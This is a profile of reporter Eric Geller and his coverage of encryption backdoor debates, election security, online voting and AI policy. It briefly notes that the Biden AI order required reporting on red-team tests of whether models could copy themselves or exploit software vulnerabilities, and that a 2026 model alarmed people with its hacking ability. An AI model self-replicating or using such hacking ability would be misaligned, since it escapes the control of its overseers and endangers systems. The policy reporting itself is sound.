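# Eric Geller: reporting on cybersecurity and AI policy since 2014

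## The Daily Dot and the encryption debate, 2014–2016

Eric Geller is a Washington journalist who has covered technology policy and cybersecurity since 2014. He is a senior reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication for people who defend computer networks.

Geller graduated from Kenyon College with a degree in political science in 2014 and joined the Daily Dot, an online news outlet, the same year. The Daily Dot's listings show that he was writing about net neutrality by that September. He moved to Politico in June 2016, according to a Politico biography reprinted by WPR. Catholic News Agency (2023) used his LinkedIn profile to date his departure. He then worked for The Messenger, a news site that opened in May 2023 and closed in January 2024. *Cybersecurity Dive hires Geller as senior reporter* (Roush, 2025) reports that he then freelanced for about a year and gives the start date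 of his current job.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Degree in political science, Kenyon College |
| 2014 – 2016 | The Daily Dot: morning editor, then politics and technology policy |
| June 2016 – January 2023 | Politico: cybersecurity reporter |
| 2023 – early 2024 | The Messenger: senior reporter, cybersecurity |
| About spring 2024 – April 2025 | Freelance |
| Since 21 April 2025 | Cybersecurity Dive: senior reporter |

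A cybersecurity policy reporter covers how governments respond to hacking, and usually much of the hacking itself. Cybersecurity Dive describes Geller's beat as federal policy, the government's dealings with private companies, its response to artificial intelligence, and the protection of critical infrastructure, which includes sectors such as power, water, hospitals and telecoms whose failure would endanger the public. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps government and industry defend themselves, often by publishing guidance like that covered in Geller's *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI investigates computer crime. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps design American ones, two jobs that can conflict. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)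 writes technical standards, including those for encryption. The White House, which sits above these agencies, has its own national cyber director. Geller also covers vacancies. He noted in *Trump picks Palantir cybersecurity executive to lead CISA* (2026) that the agency's top post had been empty for the president's entire second term, and two weeks later he reported on another temporary appointment in *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director* (2026).

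Geller started covering cybersecurity before CISA existed. At the Daily Dot, he spent much of his time on the encryption dispute between the FBI and smartphone makers.

### Comey's complaint

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, in effect a very long secret number, can read it. In September 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that even it could no longer extract their contents. A month later the FBI's director, James Comey, gave a speech titled *Going Dark* (2014) at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

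Comey argued that if only the suspect holds the key, a judge's order to intercept messages or search a phone yields nothing. In his view, investigators then keep the legal authority but lose the technical ability, because of a private company's design decision rather than a vote in Congress. FedScoop reported that he feared missing predators, violent criminals and terrorist cells, and he asked for a national conversation about how far companies should go. He denied wanting a backdoor and said the FBI wanted to use "the front door", with clear guidance in law.

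The point about who decides is fair, and the technical objections don't address it, because they concern whether anyone can build the door he was asking for.

Geller took up that question in *The rise of the new Crypto War*, a feature of well over 10,000 words that the Daily Dot published on 10 July 2015, two days after Comey testified at two Senate hearings on encryption. The title refers to the "Crypto Wars", the security community's name for its fight with the government over encryption in the 1990s.

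### Why a spare key is hard to keep

A backdoor is a built-in way for someone other than the user, here the government, to read protected data. Geller describes two designs. One gives officials direct access to a service, where they read messages unencrypted. The other gives them a special key to decrypt traffic they have intercepted in the usual way. The key may unlock all the data on a product or only one user's.

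Key escrow means storing copies of encryption keys until the authorities produce a court order. In Geller's account, the company holds the keys. *History of the First Crypto War* (Schneier, 2015) describes 1990s schemes in which a government-certified third party would have kept a key to every device. Both arrangements create a security risk because a copy of the key exists outside the user's control.

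Anyone who stole a single master key could read everything, so the obvious precaution is to split the key into pieces and store each in its own hardware security module, a device built to guard keys. To decrypt a message, officials would then have to bring the pieces together, perhaps from several facilities deliberately cut off from the internet. That is slow, and the cases the FBI often cites, such as a kidnapped child or a plot in progress, need an immediate response. Sending the pieces to "trusted stores" over the internet would save time, but the system would then have to transmit its most valuable secret and confirm that it had reached the right place. Joseph Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Geller that this brings back all the ordinary problems of secure communication.

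Daniel Weitzner of MIT said that storing the keys around the country would give thieves more places to try, but if a single module were kept at FBI headquarters, other police forces could not reach it in time. Hundreds of judges can approve wiretaps and thousands of police departments would want to use the system, so many people would hold credentials that an impostor could trick them into giving up. Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon University said that if the key were split, determined attackers would look for both halves.

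Geller cited the 2011 breach of RSA, one of the oldest security companies, as a precedent. Hackers tricked their way into RSA's servers and stole the master keys to its login devices. A few months later, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin announced that intruders had used the weakness to take military secrets. Nadia Heninger, then at the University of Pennsylvania, said the theft of an escrowed key could be worse in one respect, because a thief who copied the key could use it to listen passively to intercepted traffic without being detected.

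### The wiretap law of 1994

Much of the feature is legal history, because Congress had already fought over these questions. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) dates from 25 October 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, though Geller has it becoming law on 1 January 1995. Phone companies had always had to carry out wiretaps when officers arrived with a warrant, but before CALEA they had no duty to prepare for them. The U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* requires a carrier to make sure that its equipment can quickly isolate a customer's communications for the government.

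The law's exemptions mattered more to the 2015 argument than the duty it imposed. The government may not use the law to require or forbid particular designs. The law does not cover information services, a category that includes email providers, social networks and messaging apps. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Geller that each of these exemptions was enough on its own to keep the law from forcing Apple to change its software.

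Geller reads the last exemption too narrowly. He writes that a carrier such as Verizon could offer encryption but would have to undermine it whenever the FBI asked. The clause, which he reprints in full, requires a carrier to decrypt calls only if it both provided the encryption and holds the key, so a carrier that kept no key would be exempt.

The exemptions came out of a bargain. Civil-liberties groups concluded they could not stop the bill, so they worked to limit it to telephones, and the EFF publicly supported the result. That decision split the EFF, and one faction became the Center for Democracy & Technology. Geller's source is Lee Tien, an EFF lawyer, and Geller notes that Tien was not there at the time and heard the account from colleagues.

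About ten years later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which interprets CALEA, partly undid the bargain. The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned the FCC in March 2004, and in 2005 it concluded that the law applied to companies providing broadband over their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network. Its chairman argued in *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin* (2005) that the new services were growing exponentially and that the needs of law enforcement were "of paramount importance". Geller reports that a federal appeals court refused to suspend the order. According to Converge Digest, the court in fact went further and affirmed it.

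The extension covered companies that sell internet access, such as Comcast, but not companies that build products on top of the internet, such as Google and Apple. Comey was worried about Google's and Apple's encryption, and compelling those companies would have required a new law.

### What the cryptographers objected to

Several of the objections Geller collected apply to any backdoor, not just escrow. A company monitors its own encryption and responds to attacks, but Schoen said it cannot do this for a backdoor that other people run, because they need not tell the company what precautions they take. A backdoor also provides no way to distinguish one user from another. "A vulnerability is a vulnerability," said Tien; the term refers to a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

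The piece's strongest evidence comes from real phone networks. Hackers used a government backdoor at the Greek carrier Vodafone-Panafon to steal data belonging to the mayor of Athens and more than 100 officials, and investigators in Italy found a spy ring inside Telecom Italia. Hall said that in both cases someone had activated dormant wiretap functions. That danger returned to the news in 2024, when Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecom companies, reportedly reached American wiretap systems. The piece's other precedent is the Clipper chip, a 1993 NSA design that would have given each device a key the government could obtain with a warrant. The cryptographer Matt Blaze published a paper on its flaws a year later, and the government eventually abandoned the chip.

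Jonathan Mayer, then a graduate student at Stanford, used Google's Android system to show how far a mandate would have to extend. A backdoor in the phone's own storage would achieve little if apps could encrypt data themselves, so Google would also have to alter the code library that many developers use. Some apps use other libraries, and Google would have to find and remove those. Users could still turn to other app stores, or to web apps that need no installation, so the government would then have to block websites. Alex Stamos, then Yahoo's security chief, raised the separate problem of foreign governments when he asked the NSA's director, Mike Rogers, whether American companies should build the same access for China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Rogers replied that he thought "we can work our way through this".

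Days before the feature appeared, fifteen specialists published the fullest statement of the case against Comey. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) listed the questions that any proposal for government access would have to answer. It concluded, in a passage Statewatch quotes, that legislators should reject the idea unless they received a concrete technical plan and adequate answers. No such plan existed. Comey and his deputies said they wanted a discussion but never described a system. Schoen suggested this was because experts can find the flaws in a specific design.

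Geller also uses the story of Dual_EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption, to explain why so few of these people trusted official assurances. The NSA designed the method so that it could break encryption built on it, and submitted it to NIST for approval in 2006. Reuters later revealed that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to adopt it. NIST removed the method from its recommendations on 26 June 2015, two weeks before the feature ran. Heninger told Geller that some experts now wanted to abandon sound standards just because the NSA had contributed to them, and that this made everyone less secure.

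### Whom he asked, and whose side he took

Geller interviewed twelve named people and one unnamed former Obama administration official. Six of the twelve worked for the EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology or the American Civil Liberties Union, and four were academics. The other two were Republican congressmen, Jason Chaffetz and Will Hurd. Both criticized the FBI, though Hurd, a former CIA officer, sympathized with the difficulty police were in. Nobody on the list argues for Comey's position. The experts are also less independent than they appear, because Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University and Weitzner both co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, which Geller cites without mentioning their involvement.

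Geller did seek interviews with the other side. The FBI refused to make any senior official available, including Amy Hess, who had represented it at an April hearing of the House Subcommittee on Information Technology (2015). A spokesman repeatedly declined to answer specific questions, including how the bureau read CALEA's exemptions, and said only that it was seeking no new authorities. The office of Daniel Conley, a Massachusetts district attorney who had asked Congress at the same hearing to extend CALEA to smartphones, also declined an interview. The NSA did not reply. Apple, Google and Microsoft would not provide executives and referred him to public statements. Geller records each of these refusals and quotes at length from speeches and testimony, so a reader does learn what Comey thought. But no one answers the cryptographers point by point, which a retired agent or another prosecutor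 might have done.

Geller takes a side in the piece, in his own voice. He writes that the FBI's requests for more dialogue appear to be "little more than a stalling tactic". He also states as fact that engineers cannot build what the bureau wants without creating serious vulnerabilities, and attributes this to the mathematics of cryptography. His interviews support a weaker claim. Green told him that all the techniques were known, but that he did not know whether anyone could make them work at scale. A second key is mathematically possible, and the difficulties that Hall, Weitzner and Christin describe are the engineering and human problems of guarding it. Those problems still make a strong case against Comey, but the case is a judgment about risk, and a reader could accept it and still think the risk worth taking. Hall came close to conceding this when he acknowledged that his position meant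 losing evidence in some child abduction and terrorism cases.

The feature reports that state investigators encountered encryption in 41 wiretaps in 2013 and failed to break it in nine; in 2014 they encountered it in 22 and failed in two. Geller offers these figures as some evidence that the FBI had exaggerated the problem. But they cover only messages intercepted in transit, while Comey's complaint about Apple concerned data stored on locked phones. Geller endorses no bill and does not say what the government should do. The calls for action come from Hurd, who wanted President Obama to publicly rule out backdoors.

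### The locked iPhone and the Senate bill

The encryption debate turned to an actual case in February 2016, when a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the suspects in the San Bernardino shooting, which had killed 14 people. Unlike the feature, Geller's story the next day, *iPhone unlocking court order prompts familiar battle lines in Congress*, sets statements from members of Congress against one another with almost no comment. Senator Ron Wyden warned that the ruling could force companies to build hacking tools for the government. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that there was a valid warrant, and that the county, which owned the phone, had consented to the search. Others, including Senator Mark Warner, thought that courts should not be settling the matter. The story gives the FBI's defenders as fair a hearing as its critics,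 perhaps because this time they were willing to talk.

The Justice Department backed down after a third party offered it another way into the phone. Meanwhile, Feinstein and Senator Richard Burr drafted the statute that Comey had lacked. Their bill would have required companies served with a warrant to hand over data in "intelligible" form, effectively outlawing end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating hold the keys. The Daily Dot's listings show that Geller followed the bill through April 2016, covering the civil-liberties groups' appeal to Obama, the final text and the technology companies' letter of protest.

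On 28 April Geller tested the senators' main argument in *Top security experts say senators behind anti-encryption bill are ‘woefully ignorant’*. Burr and Feinstein had written in the *Wall Street Journal* that companies already hold vast amounts of customer data that they can read, such as card numbers and purchase histories, so giving access to encrypted data need not weaken their systems. Green replied that hackers steal such data every week. Jonathan Ździarski, a forensic scientist, added that police can already demand whatever a company holds, and that the bill was aimed at data companies had chosen not to collect. Geller gave the example of Apple, which could not open a new iPhone but still gave police complete copies of iCloud backups because it held the keys to those. The headline favours the experts, and every expert he quotes opposes the bill, but near the end he also describes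 how each side saw the other. The bill's supporters thought that technologists disliked government oversight and were giving up on a solution too easily, while the technologists thought that Congress did not understand the mathematics.

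## Politico and The Messenger, 2016–2024

At Politico, Geller's coverage broadened beyond encryption. According to his Daily Dot author page, updated after he left that site, he focused on policymaking at the White House and at the Justice, State and Commerce departments. Justice prosecutes hackers, State negotiates with other governments over conduct in cyberspace, and Commerce includes NIST. His 2022 profile for IGF-USA, an internet governance forum, also lists the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, as well as election security, corporate data breaches and global malware outbreaks.

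### Politico Pro and Morning Cybersecurity

According to the Politico biography in WPR's *Eric Geller*, he covered cybersecurity for Politico Pro, a subscription service for policy professionals. While general news sites choose stories to attract as many readers as possible, Pro sells fast, detailed coverage to a much smaller group, such as lobbyists, company lawyers and officials, whose work may depend on a single rule or budget line.

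In 2019, Politico sent its Morning Cybersecurity newsletter to Pro subscribers at 6 a.m. and to everyone else at 10 a.m. Politico's *A word with Chris Lynch, head of the Defense Digital Service* (2016) gave all readers highlights of an interview with a Pentagon technology official, but only subscribers could open the full version.

The contents were often too specialized for a newspaper. Starks (2019), in *DHS highlights progress on DNS tampering prevention efforts*, reported that federal agencies had finished about 75 percent of the tasks in a CISA emergency order meant to stop hackers from diverting web traffic and email by altering the internet's address records. CISA's director, Chris Krebs, said the hardest task was adding a second login check, because many agencies had handed their records to outside providers that could not support one. The same edition noted that the chairman of the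 federal energy regulator was having second thoughts about mandatory security standards for gas pipelines, which was more pressing news for a pipeline company's lawyer than for most readers.

Geller contributed to the newsletter and sometimes filled in as its author, but the dated editions do not show him as its regular author. Starks ran it, according to MeriTalk's *Tim Starks*. The 26 September 2016 edition carries Geller's byline (Geller, 2016), probably because he was covering for Starks, who was taking part of that month off. The February 2019 edition is by Starks "with help from" Geller and Martin Matishak. In May 2022, Geller told readers in *The cyber community's NDAA wish list* (Geller, 2022) that he was filling in for Sam Sabin, who worked on the newsletter before changing jobs that summer (*Axios Codebook*, 2022).

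As a stand-in, Geller added analysis to the items he compiled. In the debate-day edition, he wrote that Trump had at times shown little deep knowledge of cybersecurity. In interviews with *The New York Times*, Trump had called the country "obsolete in cyber" and said that Americans did not know where attacks came from. Geller wrote that experts strongly disputed both opinions.

### The White House cyber coordinator

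In May 2018, Geller reported that the White House was preparing to abolish the role of cybersecurity coordinator, a week before it did so. Healthcare Innovation's *White House eliminates cybersecurity coordinator role* (2018) credits him by name. John Bolton had recently become national security adviser, and the coordinator, Rob Joyce, was returning to the NSA, where he had once led an elite hacking unit.

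The coordinator's job was to get agencies with different interests to follow one policy. Politico's story, as excerpted in *Bolton Pushing To Eliminate White House Cyber Job*, said the coordinator led a team on the National Security Council, the president's foreign and defense policy staff, that handled issues ranging from election security to encryption and digital warfare. The story relied on unnamed sources, two of whom said Bolton's deputy, Mira Ricardel, supported eliminating the job. A former official said she was considering taking over the cyber work herself. Outside experts and former council officials warned that eliminating the job would undo years of progress and signal that cybersecurity no longer mattered.

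Anonymous sources on a White House job may have a stake in it, so readers had some reason for caution. On 15 May, Politico obtained written confirmation in an email from Christine Samuelian, an aide to Bolton. "The role of cyber coordinator will end," she told the staff, as quoted in The Hill's *Trump administration eliminates top cyber post*. She cited Alexander Hamilton's case for an energetic executive as a reason to remove a layer of bureaucracy. Axios' *White House eliminates cyber coordinator post* (2018) credited Politico with the news, and CyberScoop's *Bolton eliminates White House cybersecurity coordinator position* confirmed it through a serving official.

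The White House argued that the council's senior directors could do the work with less bureaucracy and more accountability. Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the decision an "enormous step backwards". IAPP's *House Dems introduce legislation to create a top cybersecurity position* reports that he wanted a designated expert in the White House to coordinate the policies of the many agencies that share responsibility for cybersecurity. He and his colleagues introduced a bill that would have created a National Office for Cyberspace. Congress later created the post of national cyber director in a defense law enacted in January 2021.

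### Voting machines without paper

A paperless voting machine stores votes only in its own memory, so if the software is faulty or someone has tampered with it, a recount merely rereads the same memory. With a paper record, voters can check their votes before casting them, and election workers can later compare the papers with the electronic totals. PBS's *12 percent of voters use paperless machines vulnerable to hacking* gives these as the security experts' reasons for preferring paper.

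On 5 August 2019 Geller launched a page that tracked every state and county still using paperless voting machines. In the announcement, reproduced by Election Law Blog (2019), he said that he had spent five months on it and that it showed whether each place planned to upgrade and how much progress it had made. Local officials run American elections, so a national total would not tell voters which machines their own polling places use.

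The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, estimated that as many as 16 million people nationwide would vote on paperless machines in 2020, down from 27.5 million in 2016. It also cited a Politico survey in which many election officials had been "slow to buy paper-based machines", partly because they lacked money.

That shortage divided Congress. Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell was among the Republicans who said that the states needed no more federal funding. House Democrats wanted national security standards for elections and argued that local officials could not hold off foreign governments without federal help. Representative Rodney Davis, an Illinois Republican, told reporters in February 2019 that such standards would "nationalize" elections and make them easier to attack, but in the newsletter's account he did not explain how. He also objected, more practically, that a law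 requiring certain equipment without paying for it "would break many of our local counties". The survey's finding about money supports that second objection, but it also counts against McConnell's view that the states had enough.

Geller returned to the subject for Politico Pro before the 2022 midterm elections. He found that seven states had replaced their paperless machines since 2016, but that voters in eight still used machines without a hack-proof record. He traced the problem to the 2000 presidential election, when trouble with punchcard ballots pushed many jurisdictions toward electronic machines over the objections of security experts. Russian interference in 2016 then pushed them back to paper, often through new machines that print a ballot, which helps only if the voter reads it.

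In the same story he described the claim that Trump's opponents had stolen the 2020 election as false, in his own voice, and noted that many Republicans were campaigning on it. Paperless machines make such a claim harder to answer, because officials can only vouch for the software and have no paper ballots to count by hand in front of doubters.

### Why not vote online?

The coronavirus pandemic gave people a reason to vote from home. Michigan Public (2020) reported that at least 36 voters and poll workers had tested positive after Wisconsin's primary. Postal ballots were the obvious alternative, but Eric Bridges of the American Council of the Blind said they left some people behind. More than 70 disability groups signed his letter urging Congress to support online voting.

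Some election officials agreed. *We must consider secure online voting* (2020), an opinion piece by officials from two states, pointed out that many Americans already voted online. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia let some voters return absentee ballots by email, and five more let some use a web portal. West Virginia had let overseas residents and troops vote by mobile device in 2018 and was extending the option to people with physical disabilities, according to Axios' *Why we're still not voting online, even in a pandemic*.

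Geller published an article on online voting on 8 June 2020, the day before West Virginia's primary. KFF Health News' *Ensuring Online Voting Is Secure Could Take A Decade* lists it under the headline *Why America Isn't Ready For Online Voting*. He had new evidence from researchers at MIT and the University of Michigan, who had reported flaws a day earlier in the online voting product that West Virginia and Delaware were using. They warned that attackers could change results without anyone noticing.

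He built the story around a question that supporters of online voting often ask, which is why people can bank online but not vote online. In the version abridged in Slashdot's *Some States Have Embraced Online Voting. It's a Huge Risk*, he replies that a bank knows who made each payment, so a customer can dispute a fraudulent charge and the bank can trace and refund it. A secret ballot deliberately cuts the link between the voter and the vote to protect people from bribery and blackmail. After casting a ballot, the voter cannot confirm that officials counted it correctly, and nobody can reverse it.

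An online ballot also passes through servers that election officials do not control, and researchers had not worked out how to apply end-to-end encryption to internet voting. Even if they did, malware on the voter's phone or computer could interfere with the ballot before it was encrypted, and officials have no way to inspect millions of private devices. Attackers could also target the election website, flood the system with bad data, or recruit an employee. Joe Kiniry, chief scientist of the election technology firm Free & Fair, counted "literally hundreds of different threats". Geller wrote that virtually every audit of an internet voting system had found serious weaknesses, although some were much harder to exploit than others.

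Election officials who favored internet voting said the experts overstated the risks. The audits are strong evidence against this, and states' existing acceptance of ballots by email shows only that the practice is common. The disability groups have a better argument, because a blind voter who needs someone else to fill in a paper ballot already loses secrecy and must choose between two flawed methods. That may justify a limited exception, but it does not make online voting safe for everyone.

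Voting by mail was also a stronger alternative than its critics suggested. A *Washington Post* analysis, which KFF Health News summarized alongside Geller's story, found that officials in three states had flagged 372 possible cases of double voting or voting on behalf of dead people among about 14.6 million ballots cast by mail.

According to Geller's story, secure internet voting would require end-to-end encryption for the ballot and devices that can prove they are free of malware. Kiniry said this would take a long and expensive collaboration among nearly all the big hardware and software makers. Some experts thought it could be a decade or more before the country could safely elect its leaders online.

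### Krebs and SolarWinds

Two events at the end of 2020 changed the cybersecurity beat. In November, Trump fired Krebs after CISA publicly contradicted claims of widespread election fraud. In December, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. Thousands of customers installed the update, and the hackers used it to enter several federal agencies. The victims had followed the normal security advice to install updates from a trusted supplier. The breach made the security of suppliers' software a central concern of federal policy.

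### From Politico to The Messenger

Geller left Politico in January 2023. On 31 December 2022, he had posted an insulting tweet about Pope Benedict XVI, who had died that day. He deleted it within hours and called it offensive and "in poor judgment". A Politico spokesman said the tweet clearly violated the company's social media policy and was under review. Catholic News Agency could not establish whether Geller resigned or Politico dismissed him.

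He next joined The Messenger, an expensive attempt to build a large general news outlet quickly. According to Poynter's *The Messenger*, it opened with 175 journalists and an interview with Trump, and aimed to employ as many as 550 within a year.

The Messenger ran out of money and closed on 31 January 2024. Semafor reported that the board had discussed closing the site in December, which the company disputed at the time. On 5 January the founder, Jimmy Finkelstein, told editorial staff that he needed to raise $15 million to $20 million within two weeks, but he failed to do so. Fortune's *Journalism's apocalyptic January ends with sudden shutdown of The Messenger* (2024) reported that 300 jobs were lost. The staff received no severance. Finkelstein later maintained that the company had been on course to break even.

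The closure also took the site's articles offline, including Geller's, so it is hard to say how he covered the subject there. The Daily Beast's *Jimmy Finkelstein's The Messenger Is Shutting Down* reported that by that evening, links to the articles led to a blank page with an email address.

No AI coverage under his name has surfaced from either outlet, but The Messenger's site is gone, so this is only weak evidence that he wrote none. AI appeared in Morning Cybersecurity as early as September 2016, in an edition that Starks hosted. An item on a report from the security company Darktrace included the company's claim that attackers were already using AI to imitate legitimate users' behavior.

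## Freelance work and the 2024 forecasts on AI policy, 2024–2025

After The Messenger closed, Geller sold feature articles to several publications. His Cybersecurity Dive biography lists WIRED, The Wall Street Journal, The Cipher Brief and The Record, a news site owned by the security company Recorded Future. He had already written for WIRED in April 2023, about how poorly American farms were protected against hackers. A passage quoted in *American agriculture remains vulnerable to cyberattacks; some experts see 'previously unimaginable risks'* (2023) mentions AI only in passing, as one of the technologies creating new dangers for the industry.

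By late 2024 Geller was writing about AI policy as a subject in itself. On 11 December, five weeks after Trump's election, he discussed four of his recent stories for half an hour on the podcast *Cyber Focus*. Two, for WIRED, were about what a second Trump term would mean for AI and for cybersecurity. The others, for The Record, were about farms and software liability, the proposal to hold software makers legally responsible for harm caused by insecure products. In the McCrary Institute's *AI, Infrastructure, and Regulation with Eric Geller* (2024), he mostly reports what his sources had told him and occasionally gives his own opinion. The host, Frank Cilluffo, had a stake in some of the answers, since he had served on the commission that proposed software liability and Geller had interviewed several of his colleagues for the farm story.

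### The Biden AI order and its critics

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", roughly, powerful general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any results they had on whether a model could copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or influence events. They did not need the government's permission to release a model.

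The duty initially applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Geller's sources told him that Trump had no interest in such rules. Some of the hostility concerned bias and misinformation. Senator Ted Cruz had attacked NIST's AI guidance as "woke". Geller explained that conservatives feared the government would push AI systems to the left and censor their ideas, a complaint they had already made about election content online. He cited Elon Musk as an example of the industry's mixed feelings. Musk had called AI an existential threat and asked for regulation, but he thought preventing bias was none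 of the government's business. That objection has little bearing on the reporting duty, which does not mention bias, so Trump could have dropped the bias provisions and kept the reports.

Other critics worried that the rules could hurt competition. A small company may not have the staff to prepare reports for the government, so the rules could protect OpenAI and other established firms. Geller said these firms favored the rules. The thresholds weaken this argument, because in 2023 only very well-funded developers could consider a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The argument is stronger for biological models, where the threshold was a thousand times lower.

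One source called the reports "the camel's nose under the tent" and predicted that the government would go on to dictate how companies built AI. The order gives this fear some support, since it directed officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory. But those guidelines were for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and the order contains no similar instruction for model developers.

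When Cilluffo brought up China, Geller gave the main argument on the other side. He said that if American AI systems had vulnerabilities China could exploit, the government wanted to know about them and wanted the companies to find them first. This argument fits the order's clauses on protecting weights and training runs better than its list of tests, most of which measure what a model could help its own users do. Geller also said the order was "incentivizing" companies to report, but it had Commerce require them to.

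He was more willing to give an opinion on Chinese AI, and doubted the value of a model that could not provide information about Tiananmen Square. That is a narrow test of usefulness, and moments later he agreed that China could use AI to analyze the American personnel records it had stolen from the Office of Personnel Management.

Cilluffo then asked what Geller would recommend on AI if he were "king for the day". Geller called it a tough question and answered with the views of Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace. People abroad had told Fick that America "dropped the ball" with its social media companies, so he and others were asking whether the government should, without harming innovation, be more hands-on with AI, which already affected decisions on loans and job applications. Geller seems sympathetic to the idea but never says he agrees.

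### After the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Geller had said he thought "some of that gets scaled back significantly", so he correctly expected a cutback but underestimated how far it would go.

The revocation of Biden's AI executive order changed less than its breadth suggests, because agencies had already finished much of what Biden had asked for. "The reports have been written," Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The larger loss was in continuing oversight of new models. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Frazier (2025) expected the new administration to put less weight on safeguards.

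Geller's reading of the "woke" complaint also proved accurate. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. By April, Axios (2025) had judged that no other area of technology policy had changed as much as AI.

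The forecast held for about sixteen months. In May 2026 Tech Brew (2026) reported that the White House was considering government safety tests of models before their release, and noted that much of the plan had been in the rules Trump had undone. It attributed the change to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of which had alarmed people with its hacking ability. An order on AI and cybersecurity followed in June, but it made the testing voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the result as an ad hoc system of interventions in particular companies, with few published standards. Geller's sources were right about what Trump wanted in 2024, but the interview contains no suggestion that more capable models might change his mind.

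### The course for diplomats

Fick also appears in *The Tech Crash Course That Trains US Diplomats to Spot Threats* (Geller, 2024), a WIRED story published that July. The State Department had invited Geller to a February session of the course, which it had run since 2022. He argued that diplomats without technical training might not notice when Russian or Chinese officials used vague language to win other countries over to a censored internet. Fick aimed to have a trained officer in every embassy by the end of 2024, according to a talk published by George Washington University (2023).

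Diplomats who took the course praised it, and Washington later received more reports on other countries' technology plans. This evidence is modest because it shows that graduates wrote more about technology but doesn't show that they persuaded anyone.

The story ended with Fick's hope that the work would continue under a new president. In July 2025 the State Department dismantled his bureau, as a former employee recounts in *Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*.

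### Farm cybersecurity

Geller was more willing to make recommendations about farms. *US Government Isn’t Ready for Cyber Chaos*, published by The Record on 4 September 2024, was about the Agriculture Department (USDA), which is responsible for helping the food and farming sector protect itself. Tractors now steer by GPS, and meat plants use computers to process poultry. According to Digital Watch's *USDA faces mounting criticism over cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, one of the worst possibilities is that hackers tamper with food safety data to hide or fake a disease outbreak.

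The USDA gave the job to a small office that also had other duties. The office requested $2.4 million for one year, according to a Cipher Brief article by another writer. On the podcast, Geller compared the office with the Energy Department, which has an entire wing for cybersecurity and emergencies. One of his sources regularly visited a local extension office, where the government advises farmers, and found brochures on planting crops but nothing about securing an account.

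The department said it was committed to improving, "despite the limited funding allocated by Congress". Scott Algeier, who runs the industry's information-sharing group, thought the department was doing well as a coordinator while CISA handled the technical work. That defense is reasonable as long as CISA has enough staff to do that work.

Cilluffo wondered why a 2021 ransomware attack on the meat processor JBS had led to so little government action, when one on Colonial Pipeline that year had led to new security rules. Geller thought the lines at gas stations explained the difference. He said policymakers respond to a visible crisis, and television had shown nothing similar after the JBS attack.

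"The answer is funding," Geller said of the USDA. He credited his sources with the idea, but added his own order of priorities, with money and voluntary help first and regulation only once the sector could comply. He also suggested that the department could arrange to send out CISA's experts instead of hiring a full team of its own. The interview contains few other policy recommendations.

Events have not gone as Geller hoped. Investigate Midwest's *'Farming in the dark'* reports that the department's secretary has embraced Trump's downsizing, though it doesn't single out cybersecurity. According to research by the security company Check Point, reported in *Hackers Are Targeting US Farms and Food Companies* (Ashford, 2025), attacks on agriculture have risen by 101 percent worldwide in a year and by 38 percent in the United States. Farms are still not among hackers' main targets.

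### Who pays for bad software?

Most software licenses disclaim the maker's liability if the product fails. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and experts set up by Congress, wanted to change that. In *The struggle for software liability*, published in The Record in October 2024, Geller opens by calling the liability proposal the one glaring exception among proposals that the government had otherwise almost entirely adopted. But he later writes that roughly 80 percent of the commission's 82 recommendations had succeeded, which leaves about sixteen that had not.

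The hardest part is deciding how secure software must be. Lawyers call this a standard of care, the minimum a company must meet to defend itself in court. The commission wanted to protect companies that fixed known vulnerabilities. Jim Dempsey of Stanford University told Geller that this was too narrow, because makers should also answer for flaws that sensible coding would have prevented. Another proposal would set a deadline for adopting practices that eliminate whole classes of flaws, and then hold companies liable if they ignored them. Product liability law covers products, but the industry treats software as a service, so Congress would probably have to reclassify it.

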